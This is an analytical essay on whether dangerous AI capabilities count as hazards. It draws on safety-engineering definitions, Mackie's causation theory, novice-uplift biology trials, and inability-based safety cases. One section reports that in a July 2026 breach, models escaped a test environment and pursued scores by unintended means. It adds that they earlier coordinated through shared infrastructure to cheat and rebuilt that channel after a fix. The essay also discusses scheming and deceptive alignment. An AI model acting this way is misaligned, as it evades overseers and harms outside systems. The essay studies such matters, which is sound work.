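CSIS lists the effect on defence as a separate item for evaluators to measure, which seems right. A single score that subtracted defenders' gains from attackers' gains might be near zero, even though a hospital group with its own security team could be safer and a dental clinic with outdated booking software could be more exposed.

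## Whether a capability can be a hazard

If the danger of a skill depends on who uses it and where, it isn't obvious that the skill alone can be a hazard. Khlaaf and Myers West hold that it can't. They make the case in a few dense sentences, which unpack into four steps:

1. A hazard belongs to a system in a setting.
2. A capability evaluation describes a model apart from any setting.
3. So the finding of a capability evaluation is not a hazard.
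4. So anyone who treats the finding as a hazard leaves the hazard analysis undone.

They call safety "context-sensitive" and write that capability evaluations are "not context- or safety-specific hazards or failure modes" as safety engineers define those terms. They conclude by objecting that AI companies are replacing traditional safety assessment with broad capability testing.

An example in Khlaaf's earlier paper suggests that hazards depend on the setting. Designers want a self-driving car to be able to change lanes so that it can get into the correct one before a turn. For safety, the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The ability to change lanes is the same on an empty road as in heavy traffic, but the danger exists only when somebody else is nearby.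 Measuring the ability on an empty test track would therefore not show how often the car would cut in front of a motorcyclist.

### Rival definitions

Safety engineers define "hazard" in different ways, and the claim that a hazard is a property of a system in a particular setting is true under only some of those definitions.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 has the definition of a hazard that most easily includes capabilities. A "potential source of harm" doesn't have to be part of a system or in any particular place, so the sealed bottle of drain cleaner counts. Whether a capability counts depends on how literally one takes the word "source". In a poisoning, most people would say the source of the harm is the poison, not the library book that explained how to make it. A model that explains a synthesis is closer to the book, while a model that breaks into a server by itself is closer to the poison, because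 its own actions cause the damage. The definition therefore covers the ability to do harm more easily than the ability to help someone else do it, and developers' worries about biological and chemical weapons are mostly about models helping people make them.

Khlaaf recommends a different standard as a basis for assessing AI systems: MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety. It defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an unplanned event or series of events that kills, injures or does damage. "Condition" is broad enough to include a model's having a certain skill, but mishaps are unintentional. If a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon that works, the resulting deaths are intended. On a strict reading, they aren't a mishap, so the skill that helped wasn't a hazard. By contrast, an AI agent wiping a company's database while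 trying to tidy it would clearly be a mishap.

The restriction to accidents makes sense in a standard for people who build weapons, because the deaths a weapon is meant to cause are not accidents. But it excludes the deliberate attacks that make up much of developers' threat models. Khlaaf's definition, "conditions that can result in a system producing harm", has no such restriction, and she accepts that a security threat can lead to a hazard or count as one.

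Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines a hazard more strictly. In STPA, her method of hazard analysis, a hazard is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions. The state must be a state of the whole system, and a model is usually only one component, alongside the software that connects the model to the outside world and the people who supervise it.

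In Leveson's method, a hazard should also be a state that designers can prevent. Listing "in flight" as a hazard is not useful, even though an aircraft in flight could crash in bad enough surroundings, because an aircraft has to fly to be of any use. Two aircraft flying too close together does count as a hazard. For a model sold to security teams, skill at finding software flaws is much like flight, because customers buy the model for that skill.

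The worst-case clause helps developers a little, because it lets analysts assume the worst about the surroundings instead of describing the actual ones. Shevlane and colleagues did roughly this when they told developers to assume misuse or misalignment. A developer about to release a chatbot could describe the state "anyone with an account can get working instructions for a weapon" and then assume the worst about the account holders. That state would count as a hazard under Leveson's definition, but it includes public access as well as the chatbot's skill.

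The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report defines a hazard as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm. A capability is neither an event nor an activity, so it is not a hazard under this definition. It fits better under "risk factors", which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as "properties or conditions that can increase the likelihood or severity of harm". The glossary's example is poor cybersecurity, which makes it easier for malicious people to get hold of an AI system. A dangerous capability fits the definition well because it is also a property that can make harm more likely or more severe.

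ISO 31073, an international vocabulary for risk management, has a similarly broad term, "risk source", which it defines as an element that has the potential to give rise to risk, alone or in combination. A capability qualifies because "in combination" covers things that create no risk by themselves. But the standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the effect can be good. A company's promising product could therefore be a risk source, so calling a capability one isn't much of a warning.

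*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) turns these terms into a machine-readable vocabulary for companies that have to document their AI systems under EU law. It treats hazards and threats as two kinds of risk source. It lists 32 capabilities with the terms that describe an AI system, and 44 risk sources with the terms that describe risk. This is only weak support for Khlaaf and Myers West, because Golpayegani and colleagues use "capabilities" for the abilities that let a system serve its purpose, such as facial recognition, and didn't set out to classify unwanted ones. The separation is still useful in practice, because a company can record that its exam-monitoring software analyses students' faces without also recording that something is wrong.

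Disaster researchers separate three components of risk that the other definitions combine. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) apply these components to AI in *AI-Related Risk*. The hazard is the source of potential harm, exposure is who or what could be harmed, and vulnerability is how susceptible those people or things are. If any of these is missing, there is no risk. For a volcano, Zanotti and colleagues identify the hazard primarily with the eruption and note that analysts often include its probability. A capability is more like the magma, which makes an eruption possible, than the eruption itself.

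Their AI examples follow the same pattern. The hazards are errors, malfunctions and misuse, such as a missed skin cancer or malware. They describe large language models as "multi-hazard systems" because a model that can do many things can fail or be misused in many ways. On this account, a model's flexibility creates hazards, which are what happens when people use the model.

The table sets out how a capability fares under each definition.

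| Definition | What it requires | Does a capability alone qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | A potential source of harm | Arguably yes, and more clearly for what a model does itself than for help it gives |
| MIL-STD-882E | A real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap | Yes for accidents; no, read strictly, for intended harm |
| Leveson's STPA | A system state that leads to a loss in worst-case surroundings | No; the state must also include access or connections |
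| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | An event or activity that could cause harm | No |
| ISO 31073 | A "risk source", which can give rise to risk alone or in combination | Yes, but a risk source need not be a hazard |
| Disaster research | A source of potential harm, usually an event, with exposure and vulnerability counted separately | Usually no |

Khlaaf and Myers West's position is therefore well supported if they follow Leveson, but poorly supported if they follow ISO/IEC. This is a little awkward for them, because the definition of safety they quote against the AI companies comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51.

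### Four hard cases

Chemical classification is the best precedent for calling a capability a hazard. The Globally Harmonized System, a United Nations scheme that many countries use to classify and label chemicals, is based on their intrinsic properties. If a swallowed dose of 5 milligrams or less per kilogram of body weight kills half the test animals, the substance belongs in the most severe category for oral toxicity, whether or not anyone is exposed to it. A regulator could similarly classify AI models by their test scores.

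Even a chemical's "intrinsic" toxicity is measured under standard conditions. The toxic dose is for an animal that swallows the substance, and there are separate limits for skin contact and inhalation. A capability test needs similar conditions, and a threat model is the closest available equivalent. Capabilities also differ from toxicity in how directly they lead to harm. A poison harms anyone who swallows enough of it, whatever they know or want, while a model's advice on making a poison has no effect until someone understands it, wants to act on it and has the materials.

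Some chemicals that governments control are a closer analogy to advice from a model. The Chemical Weapons Convention controls a solvent used in some inks and dyes. The solvent is not very toxic, but someone could turn it into mustard gas. This suggests that people who want controls on dangerous capabilities don't first need to win the argument about the word "hazard".

Suppose a developer copies a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model does, onto a disk and puts it in a safe. The model isn't running, so it can't do anything, but it has the same absolute capabilities as before, in Sharkey and colleagues' sense. Under Guide 51, the disk is much like the bottle in the cabinet. Under MIL-STD-882E, an analyst would look for a condition that could lead to a mishap, perhaps a faulty lock on the safe.

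Under Leveson's definition, the disk becomes part of a hazard only if the worst-case surroundings include a thief who has the computers to run the model. The definition calls for a particular set of surroundings, which matters because an analyst could imagine some that make almost any object lethal. Anyone who calls the disk a hazard therefore has to describe the theft, and that description would be as much about a badly guarded safe as about the model's skill. Developers still have more reason to worry about the disk than a household has to worry about its drain cleaner, because a thief can copy the weights, leave the original where it was, and run as many copies as the available computers allow.

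The developer then loads the same weights into an AI agent that looks after the dental clinic's server, and the clinic gives it a live password so that it can install updates. The weights haven't changed, so any test run on them alone would return the same result as when they were in the safe. But the agent can now alter patients' records without anyone's approval. That is a condition that could lead to a mishap, and also a system state that leads to a loss in bad surroundings, for example if somebody emails the agent instructions that it mistakes for the clinic's. Only the definition based on events applies less clearly, because holding a password is not an event, though an agent that works all day is arguably an activity.

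If the clinic withdraws the password, this hazard disappears but the model keeps the skill. A hazard can also exist without the dangerous capability. If the clinic instead replaced the model with a much weaker one and left the password in place, the weaker model probably couldn't find an unknown flaw in anyone's software, but it might be easier to fool and more likely to delete records by mistake.

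Finally, a locksmith may be able to open nearly any door in town. Read literally, Guide 51 would class her as a hazard because she is a potential source of burglary, as is everyone strong enough to kick a door in. But no one would enter her in a hazard log, the list engineers keep of hazards they still have to deal with. The town relies on her honesty, her licence and her fear of prison.

Suppose a company could copy a locksmith and rent out the copies to anyone, at any hour, for a small fee, and that the copies usually opened the door for a caller who claimed to have lost the key. The locksmith's skill would be the same as before, but the town council would now have a hazard to log, which it could sensibly record as "strangers can get any door opened on request".

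A publicly released model is like a locksmith whom anyone can hire. The locksmith's entry in the hazard log mentions access and a willingness to help, as Khlaaf and Myers West would expect. But a developer who plans to offer a capability to everyone knows that its users will include the most dangerous people, so treating the capability itself as a hazard is a reasonable shortcut. The shortcut works less well for a model that only a few vetted employees will use.

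The choice of label also affects where people first look for controls. Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers should eliminate hazards where they can and minimise the risk where they can't. If the skill is the hazard, the obvious first move is to remove it, for example by taking material about weapons out of the training data, which Feakins and colleagues mention as an option. That is attractive for knowledge that few customers need, but removing a model's skill at finding software flaws would also take it away from the clinic's technician.

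Zanotti and colleagues make the same contrast outside AI. Governments can ban asbestos but cannot prevent volcanic eruptions, so people who live near volcanoes reduce their exposure by restricting building and their vulnerability by preparing shelters and evacuation plans. They think that nobody can reduce a general-purpose model's hazards before those hazards have been specified. They suggest limiting the model's use in areas of obvious concern, such as medical diagnosis, and starting with a small number of users. Both measures restrict how the model is used without changing its capabilities.

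### How much of a setting a threat model supplies

The second claim in the objection is that a capability evaluation describes a model apart from any setting. This fits an exam-style test well, since a model's score on a hundred questions about laboratory protocols describes the model and its test conditions. It fits an uplift trial badly, because the result depends on parts of the setting, namely who took part, what they already knew and which other tools they had.

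Evaluations that start from a threat model also name an actor and a route to harm. One way to judge how much that supplies is to compare it with what Khlaaf asks for. She wants every risk assessment of an AI system to start from its operational design domain, a concept from self-driving cars that means the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Khlaaf's version for AI has five main headings:

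- the application, such as medicine or journalism
- the people involved, including users, people whose data the system uses and people it makes decisions about
- the vector, meaning the parts of the system through which harm could enter or spread, such as sensors, training data or the user interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and religion
- the assets at stake, such as data, money and computing equipment

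In a typical threat model, a novice asks a chatbot to help make a biological weapon. This covers the people involved only in part, by identifying the attacker. The vector is the chat window, and the application is little more than "a general-purpose chatbot". The threat model usually leaves the last two headings blank, although the same pathogen would be much more dangerous in a care home than in a university.

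Disaster researchers would find similar gaps in the threat model. It describes the source of harm in some detail, but it doesn't cover how many people the attack would reach or whether their city has vaccines and spare hospital beds. It also doesn't help estimate how many novices want a biological weapon.

Some of the blanks are there because Khlaaf designed the headings for assessing each intended use separately, and a terrorist is not an intended user. If someone steals a model's weights, the stolen copy runs outside any domain designed for it. Khlaaf expects analysts to use the domain to work out how a system could exceed its safe limits, but this works best when the system has such limits, and a general-purpose model has hardly any. For deliberate misuse, then, a threat model supplies information that the engineers' usual starting point lacks. Khlaaf suggests that security specialists'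 threat modelling could feed into a larger safety assessment.

Describing the novice as a type rather than a particular person is also no great fault in a threat model. Safety engineers routinely do the same, as when the maker of a drain cleaner plans for a typical household with a typical toddler. But the maker looks for every way the cleaner could hurt that household, while a threat model usually covers only one route to harm.

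Khlaaf and Myers West also object that such measures rest on "hypothetical scenarios untethered to empirical assessments". Hazard analysis uses hypothetical scenarios too. The engineers working on the Boeing 737 needed to imagine a faulty sensor before one caused a crash. But they could have looked up how often sensors of that kind fail, whereas no one has a comparable failure rate for novices using chatbots.

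AI companies aren't the only ones with this problem. Khlaaf's own method doesn't cover estimating likelihoods, which she writes will require new techniques from fields ranging from machine learning to social science. In her informal example of a hazard, the language model with biased output, she gives a range of likelihoods but names no product, users or country. The example describes a behaviour and not just an ability, but it specifies the setting no better than many threat models do.

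The better capability evaluations describe a model in part of a setting that the developer chose beforehand, so it is too strong to say that capability evaluations leave out the setting entirely. For example, they can show that a novice with this model can complete a step that a novice with a search engine can't. Such a finding is quite close to a condition in Khlaaf's sense, unlike a bare test score.

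### A capability in place of an event

Even safety engineers can blur these distinctions. Feakins and colleagues, who want AI developers to adopt safety engineering methods, build their case study around "two hazardous events", CBRN capabilities and deceptive alignment. A model is deceptively aligned when it appears to share its developers' goals but pursues others.

The ability to explain how to make a nerve agent and deceptive alignment are both lasting conditions, not events. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent has that ability even when nobody is using it. The caption to one of the paper's diagrams labels deceptive alignment a hazard. Elsewhere, the paper refers to hazards "posed by CBRN capabilities", which keeps the capability separate from the dangers it creates. The paper also suggests that Guide 51's hazardous event is roughly what AI researchers call a threat model.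 The comparison is loose, because a threat model describes a whole route to harm, which normally contains several events.

The slip would cause trouble if someone used the case study to choose controls. Many controls work by reducing the probability of an event. If the event is "the model has CBRN capabilities", its probability is 1 once a test has confirmed the capability, and it stays there unless the developer removes the capability.

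The controls in Feakins and colleagues' worked example mostly don't remove the CBRN capability. Feakins and colleagues accept that developers can't completely design it out, because the training data is so vast. They propose reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, followed by deliberative alignment, which trains it to reason about safety rules before it answers. These techniques may leave the knowledge in place while making the model less likely to share it. If the event is defined as "CBRN capabilities", they would therefore appear to have almost no effect on it.

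These controls do affect how often the model gives a usable answer to someone who wants a weapon. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without them gives such an answer to 90 of 100 malicious requests, and a model with them does so for 5. The capability is the same in both cases, but the event is 18 times as frequent without the controls. Feakins and colleagues clearly have this event in mind, since they describe the purpose of deliberative alignment as reducing the remaining risk that harmful requests produce harmful content, but they mistakenly call the capability the hazard.

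One slip in one paper is weak evidence about a whole field, but it is an understandable slip. People tend to fill in a form with what they can measure, and a developer can test for a capability and record the result. The event "someone who wants a weapon gets a usable answer" may never have happened, or may have happened unnoticed.

### What doesn't depend on the definition

Whether a dangerous capability is a hazard depends on the definition, because standards bodies and engineers have given "hazard" several meanings for different purposes. A developer who follows Guide 51 can correctly call the ability to attack computer systems a hazard, and an engineer who follows Leveson can correctly refuse to. It would help if both stated which definition they are using.

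Khlaaf and Myers West's claim that the hazard analysis remains undone is much stronger than their claim that a capability is not a hazard, because it would hold even if a capability were a hazard. The developer would then have finished only part of one step, identifying hazards, and would still have all the later steps to do. Similarly, a drain-cleaner manufacturer that wrote down "corrosive" would have identified a hazard but would not have completed a hazard analysis.

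This conclusion also holds under the other definitions, because a capability finding lacks the probability of harm and so does not amount to a risk under any of them. If a capability is only a risk factor or a risk source, the developer has even more to show. Khlaaf and Myers West would therefore lose very little by dropping the argument about the word "hazard", and their case might even be stronger, since a developer could no longer answer them by pointing to Guide 51.

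Their criticism applies only to a company that tests for a capability and stops there, leaving the analysis unfinished. A company that goes on to study the people, access and defences around the model has used the finding as an input, which Khlaaf and Myers West call constructive.

Khlaaf points out that hazards are linked by definition to particular harms or losses that stakeholders identify. At the dental clinic, the stakeholders include a patient with a severe penicillin allergy, who would surely name a change to the allergy entry in their record as a loss. An agent could make that change with a working password and very little skill, so a search based on a list of dangerous capabilities would miss it.

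## What it means to call a capability a precondition of harm

Copying the dental clinic's records through an undiscovered flaw in its booking software takes great skill, which could come from the thief or from a model. A dangerous capability can therefore be a precondition of the theft, but it is not a precondition of a change that any agent with the password could make.

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never happens without it, and sufficient if the outcome always follows from it. Contact with the liquid is necessary for a drain-cleaner burn but not sufficient, because the person may rinse it off in time. Many things that people blame for accidents contribute to harm without being either. Leaving a cup of drain cleaner on the table makes a burn more likely, but people also burn themselves while pouring from the bottle, and a cup on a table often hurts nobody.

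### The short-circuit and the house

J. L. Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) gives a more exact account of what such a condition contributes. Mackie imagines a house fire that experts trace to an electrical short-circuit. The short-circuit wasn't necessary, since an overturned oil stove could have set the same house alight. It wasn't sufficient either, because the house would not have caught fire without inflammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right place. But the short-circuit, the material and the lack of a sprinkler were together enough to cause the fire, and the other two would not have caused it without the short-circuit.

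Mackie calls the short-circuit an inus condition, from the initials of his definition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Let P be the fire, A the short-circuit, X everything else that had to accompany it, and Y all the other sets of conditions that would have started a fire. Then P happens if and only if

(A and X) or Y

and neither A nor X is enough by itself. A is a "necessary part" because X would have failed without it. Something else might still have taken A's place, such as a spark from a faulty heater. Michael Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, avoids this ambiguity by restating the theory with "non-redundant" instead of "necessary".

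In the theft from the clinic, A is the model's skill at finding flaws. X includes the flaw, a thief who wants the records, a model that answers him, and nobody at the clinic noticing in time. Y includes other routes to the records, such as a bribed receptionist, a stolen laptop or a human expert. The model's skill is a precondition of theft by the route that combines A and X, because X would not be enough without it. It is not a precondition of stolen records in general, since a bribed receptionist could hand them over without any model.

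Some conditions are necessary for a harm however it comes about. Mackie's example is the yellow fever virus. Nobody gets yellow fever without it, though people who have had the disease or a vaccine can be exposed to it without getting sick. If a dangerous capability were like the virus, keeping it out of AI models would prevent the harm. If it were like the short-circuit, keeping it out would block only one of the ways the harm can happen.

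Mackie points out that experts can know that the short-circuit caused the fire without being able to list all of X and Y. They investigate after the house has burned, so they can infer that the rest of the set was in place. An evaluator who finds a dangerous capability before release has established only A, and no harm has yet occurred from which to infer X. The claim that a capability is part of a set that leads to harm is therefore much weaker as a forecast than as an explanation.

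Another of Mackie's cases illustrates the difference between causes and uplift. Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they hadn't, the head of their organisation would have sent others. Mackie says that Smith and Jones still caused the crime. Similarly, if a thief uses a model but would otherwise have hired an expert, the model's skill is a cause of the theft even though it provided almost no uplift. An investigator would list the model among the causes, but a developer deciding whether to release it would also want to know how many such thefts would happen anyway.

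### Seventy-seven novices with a model

If a capability were sufficient for harm, giving it to people would lead to harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with harmless materials in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for parts of the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. All participants received safety training and a short course in using language models, but no training in the laboratory techniques. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

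The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Access to the models was therefore not sufficient for success, since 73 people had it and failed. It wasn't necessary either, since five people succeeded with the internet alone. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasional use of AI tools, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

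It is harder to say whether the models contributed. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the models cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group (roughly 14 people) and 40% of the model group (roughly 31) to finish. Because so few people actually finished, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

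After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to a language model multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% probability that the effect is positive. An analysis added after seeing the data deserves less weight than a planned one, but other results also suggest a benefit. The people with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and on one task they succeeded about six days sooner.

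On the other hand, heavier use of the models did not predict success on the only task where the researchers could check this, and the groups with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

Two months earlier, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had reported a much more alarming result. Non-experts who used leading models to write a protocol, a set of step-by-step laboratory instructions, had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one compared with people using the internet alone. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, well above 1.

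Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds is not 4.7 times the chance. Suppose 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol. Their odds would be 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and the other group's would be 0.25 × 4.7 = 1.175, which is a success rate of 54%, or 2.7 times as high. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the other group's rate would be 82%, only 1.6 times as high. The Transformer article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* gave the result as "almost five times more likely", which would be about right only if success with the internet alone were very rare.

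The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measured different things. A study of written protocols can isolate what a model adds to a person's knowledge. The institute scores protocols out of ten, and a score below five means that something essential is missing. It also tested a selection of them in a laboratory. But a good protocol doesn't show that its author could carry it out. Hong and colleagues' trial included the manual work, the persistence, and the judgement needed to notice when a model is wrong. CSIS also compares the two results, and treats the first as evidence about writing protocols, not about producing anything.

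Neither study comes close to measuring the whole route to a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous process. The UK AI Security Institute warns that its evaluations don't capture every factor that will shape a capability's real-world effect.

In Mackie's terms, a model may supply one condition in the set, a workable plan, while a novice still lacks several others. A trained technician already has the manual skills and can tell when advice is wrong, so a plan may be all she lacks. A trial on undergraduates is therefore weak evidence about technicians. Nor does the protocol study establish that novices are now close to making weapons.

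The trial also doesn't settle what novices could do with later models. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. They note that specialised biology systems have since become more accurate, and that people will probably get better at asking models for help. Transformer also reports that the institute's internal studies found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to AI, which is a reason not to treat the trial as proof that models can't help. However, such successes show uplift only when measured against a comparison group, and five of Hong and colleagues' participants succeeded without a model.

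### Harm without the capability

A search that starts from dangerous capabilities looks only for sets that contain A, so it can miss the harms in Y that an AI system causes because it performs its task poorly.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose looking for both with a method adapted from the nuclear and aerospace industries, which use it to estimate the chance of rare accidents. In their scheme, a competence-based hazard arises when a system succeeds at something people don't want, and an incompetence-based hazard arises when it seems to attempt something they do want and fails. A model that finds a way into the clinic's records for a thief is an example of the first, and a chatbot that recommends adding bleach to an acidic drain cleaner is an example of the second.

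A capability and the lack of another can also combine to cause harm. Suppose the clinic asks an agent to free some space on its server. The agent writes a working program that deletes ten years of X-rays, because it doesn't realise that dentists look at old ones. A worse programmer might have written one that crashed and deleted nothing. Wisakanto and colleagues think such combinations are especially likely in AI systems, whose abilities develop unevenly. Improving one skill can therefore increase the danger from the lack of another.

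Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms, which is a reason for developers to look there first. But Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, argue that "mundane unreliability" in an AI system could also cause severe harm, and give two examples of the damage one bad software change can do. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

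By the reviewers' own definition, harm in which nobody is hurt is severe only if losses reach at least $1 billion. The first example is well above that threshold, but the second is below it. CrowdStrike's staff caused the damage without unusual skill, because they had privileged access to millions of computers and their checks failed that day. An AI system with the same access could make the same kind of mistake, and a test of its hacking ability wouldn't detect that risk.

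A developer might reply that a framework for dangerous capabilities doesn't have to cover unreliable software, which is an old problem with its own remedies. That is reasonable, provided that somebody applies those remedies.

Wisakanto and colleagues suggest a method, called bottleneck analysis, that makes the other routes easier to find. The analyst imagines one element of the situation at the highest level plausible for the system, keeps everything else fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. The element can be a capability, a body of knowledge, an affordance or the part of society that would suffer. For the dental clinic, the analyst might first imagine a much more skilful model. In another round, the analyst would keep today's model but imagine that it holds the administrator's password for every clinic in the country, which would make the chatbot's ordinary mistakes the main worry.

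They also tell analysts to look at combinations. In one of their examples, strong reasoning, detailed knowledge of computer security and privileged access together make sophisticated attack planning possible, but no two of them would be enough. The structure matches Mackie's fire, but here the analysis happens before any harm, while the access can still be withdrawn.

### What completed the set in July 2026

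In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, OpenAI's models reached another company's real systems with the very skill that their test was meant to measure. Several other conditions turned that skill into damage:

- The supposedly isolated test environment had a route to the internet.
- The models pursued a good score by means that the testers had not intended.
- Hugging Face's systems had weaknesses that the models could reach.
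- OpenAI had already seen a warning and carried on.

The last of these comes from a timeline that CSIS cites. Weeks before the breach, models in training were given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat. OpenAI discovered this when the coordination caused an outage. It fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel.

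Only the second condition is a property of the models, and it is a propensity. The others are more like the missing sprinkler in Mackie's house, because someone could have changed them without changing the models.

The capability can still be a major part of the explanation. Mackie holds that a cause is always relative to a "causal field", the background within which someone is looking for a difference. If a man who worked with radiation develops skin cancer, the radiation may explain why he fell ill now and not earlier in his life. It can't explain why he fell ill when his equally exposed colleagues did not. Similarly, capability would be a large part of the explanation for why models broke out of a test in 2026 when the models of 2023 did not. But if the question is why this test ended in a breach when tests of equally capable models did not, the answer lies in the setting or in the models'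 propensities.

The causal field also provides the best argument for treating capabilities as a warning. A condition that is always present becomes part of the background. Nearly all large computer networks have some weakness, and somebody is always willing to attack them, so few other conditions are left to supply and a strong enough skill comes close to being sufficient for harm. CSIS observes that the models in the July incident carried out much of the attack by themselves. A more capable model can also supply conditions that once had to come from outside, for example by finding its own way to the internet. Biology is different for now, because a model can't supply materials, equipment or hands-on skill, so many other conditions must still be met.

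### The inability argument

If a capability is necessary for a harm, showing that a model lacks it should rule the harm out. Developers rely on this reasoning when they argue that a model is safe in some respect because it can't do what the harm would require. This is called an inability argument, and it often forms the core of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting.

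In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketch an example of a safety case. It defines unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of at least one in ten million that an event kills 1,000 or more people. The developer then claims that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried to. To support this claim, experts draw red lines, and the developer presents evidence that the system's capabilities cross none of them. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and don't claim that such a case would be sound.

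An inability argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on what users want, on the model's propensities or on whether its safeguards hold. For example, a model that can't write a working line of code won't break into a clinic's server, even if a user asks it to.

If harm by a certain route requires a capability, and the model lacks that capability, the model can't cause harm by that route. This argument is valid, but either premise could be false, and the conclusion also has to remain true after the test.

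Calling a capability a precondition of harm means, first, that the capability is necessary for the harm. In a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness to cause such harm, so showing that the model lacks either one is enough to rule it out.

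Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed the case from outside, accept that it is clear and avoids the harder task of proving what the model's goals are. They doubt that severe harm requires so much stealth. DeepMind had supported that claim partly by saying that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, but the CrowdStrike update is a counterexample.

Nobody at CrowdStrike was scheming, and the reviewers conclude that DeepMind probably meant to cover only harm from misaligned models. But if an honest mistake can pass the ordinary checks, a deliberate one might pass them too, perhaps without exceptional stealth. Stealth may still be useful to a scheming model, but the accident leaves DeepMind without good evidence that top human-level stealth is indispensable.

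A developer can make the claim of necessity more secure by defining the route to harm more narrowly, but the conclusion then excludes fewer harms. For example, it is true almost by definition that a model that gives novices no useful help can't be the reason a novice succeeds. That conclusion covers only novices who ask for help, and leaves out trained technicians and agents that act on their own.

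It is also hard to establish that the model lacks the capability, because a model that fails a test can pass it with better elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in one test. Other researchers then put better software around the same model, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. An inability argument based on the first result would have been wrong from the start.

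How much this matters depends on which threat the developer is worried about. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart say, evaluators need only be better than attackers at drawing out what the model can do. They are probably better than amateurs, especially if they can test versions without safety training. They are much less certain to be better than a government's specialists, and they lose most of their advantage if someone steals the weights. If the threat is a system acting on its own, evaluators would have to be better than the system itself at finding its abilities, and it might be hiding some of them.

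A failed test still provides some evidence that a model lacks a capability. If well-equipped testers try many different methods for months and the model still can't do a task, an amateur is unlikely to succeed soon afterwards. Barrett and colleagues find that DeepMind's tests give moderate support to the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but weak support to the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They reach a similar conclusion about situational awareness.

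Finally, the model and its equipment have to stay as they were. Buhl and colleagues allow for some change by including a buffer in their sketch, which covers a year's expected improvement in prompting and supporting software and a certain amount of further training. Once these changes use up the buffer, the developer has to write a new safety case.

DeepMind's safety case, according to its reviewers, doesn't make clear whether "the model" includes tools, long-term memory and guardrails, or who would be using it. "Internal deployment" could mean a few research teams or a company with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also noticed a conflict that no buffer removes. The argument relies on the absence of situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth, but the developer is working to strengthen them because they make an AI product more useful.

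The reviewers worked part-time, had little contact with DeepMind, and couldn't tell whether the safety case had informed the model's release or was only research. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that DeepMind released the model based on a poor argument.

When a test does find the capability, the inability argument no longer applies, and the developer needs another reason to believe that the model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart describe evaluations as indicating the latest point at which someone must act, which is useful but doesn't measure the risk. If a necessary condition is missing, the risk by that route is zero, but if it is present, the risk could be at almost any level, depending on the other conditions. For example, tests could find the yellow fever virus in the mosquitoes of two towns, but people would be at much lower risk in the town where everyone has been vaccinated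 than in the one where nobody has.

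## Tracing the chain from capability to harm

To estimate how much risk a capability creates, an analyst has to follow it through the other conditions and judge how often each holds. Investment fraud is a convenient example because most of its steps are easy to count. The following case and its numbers are fictional.

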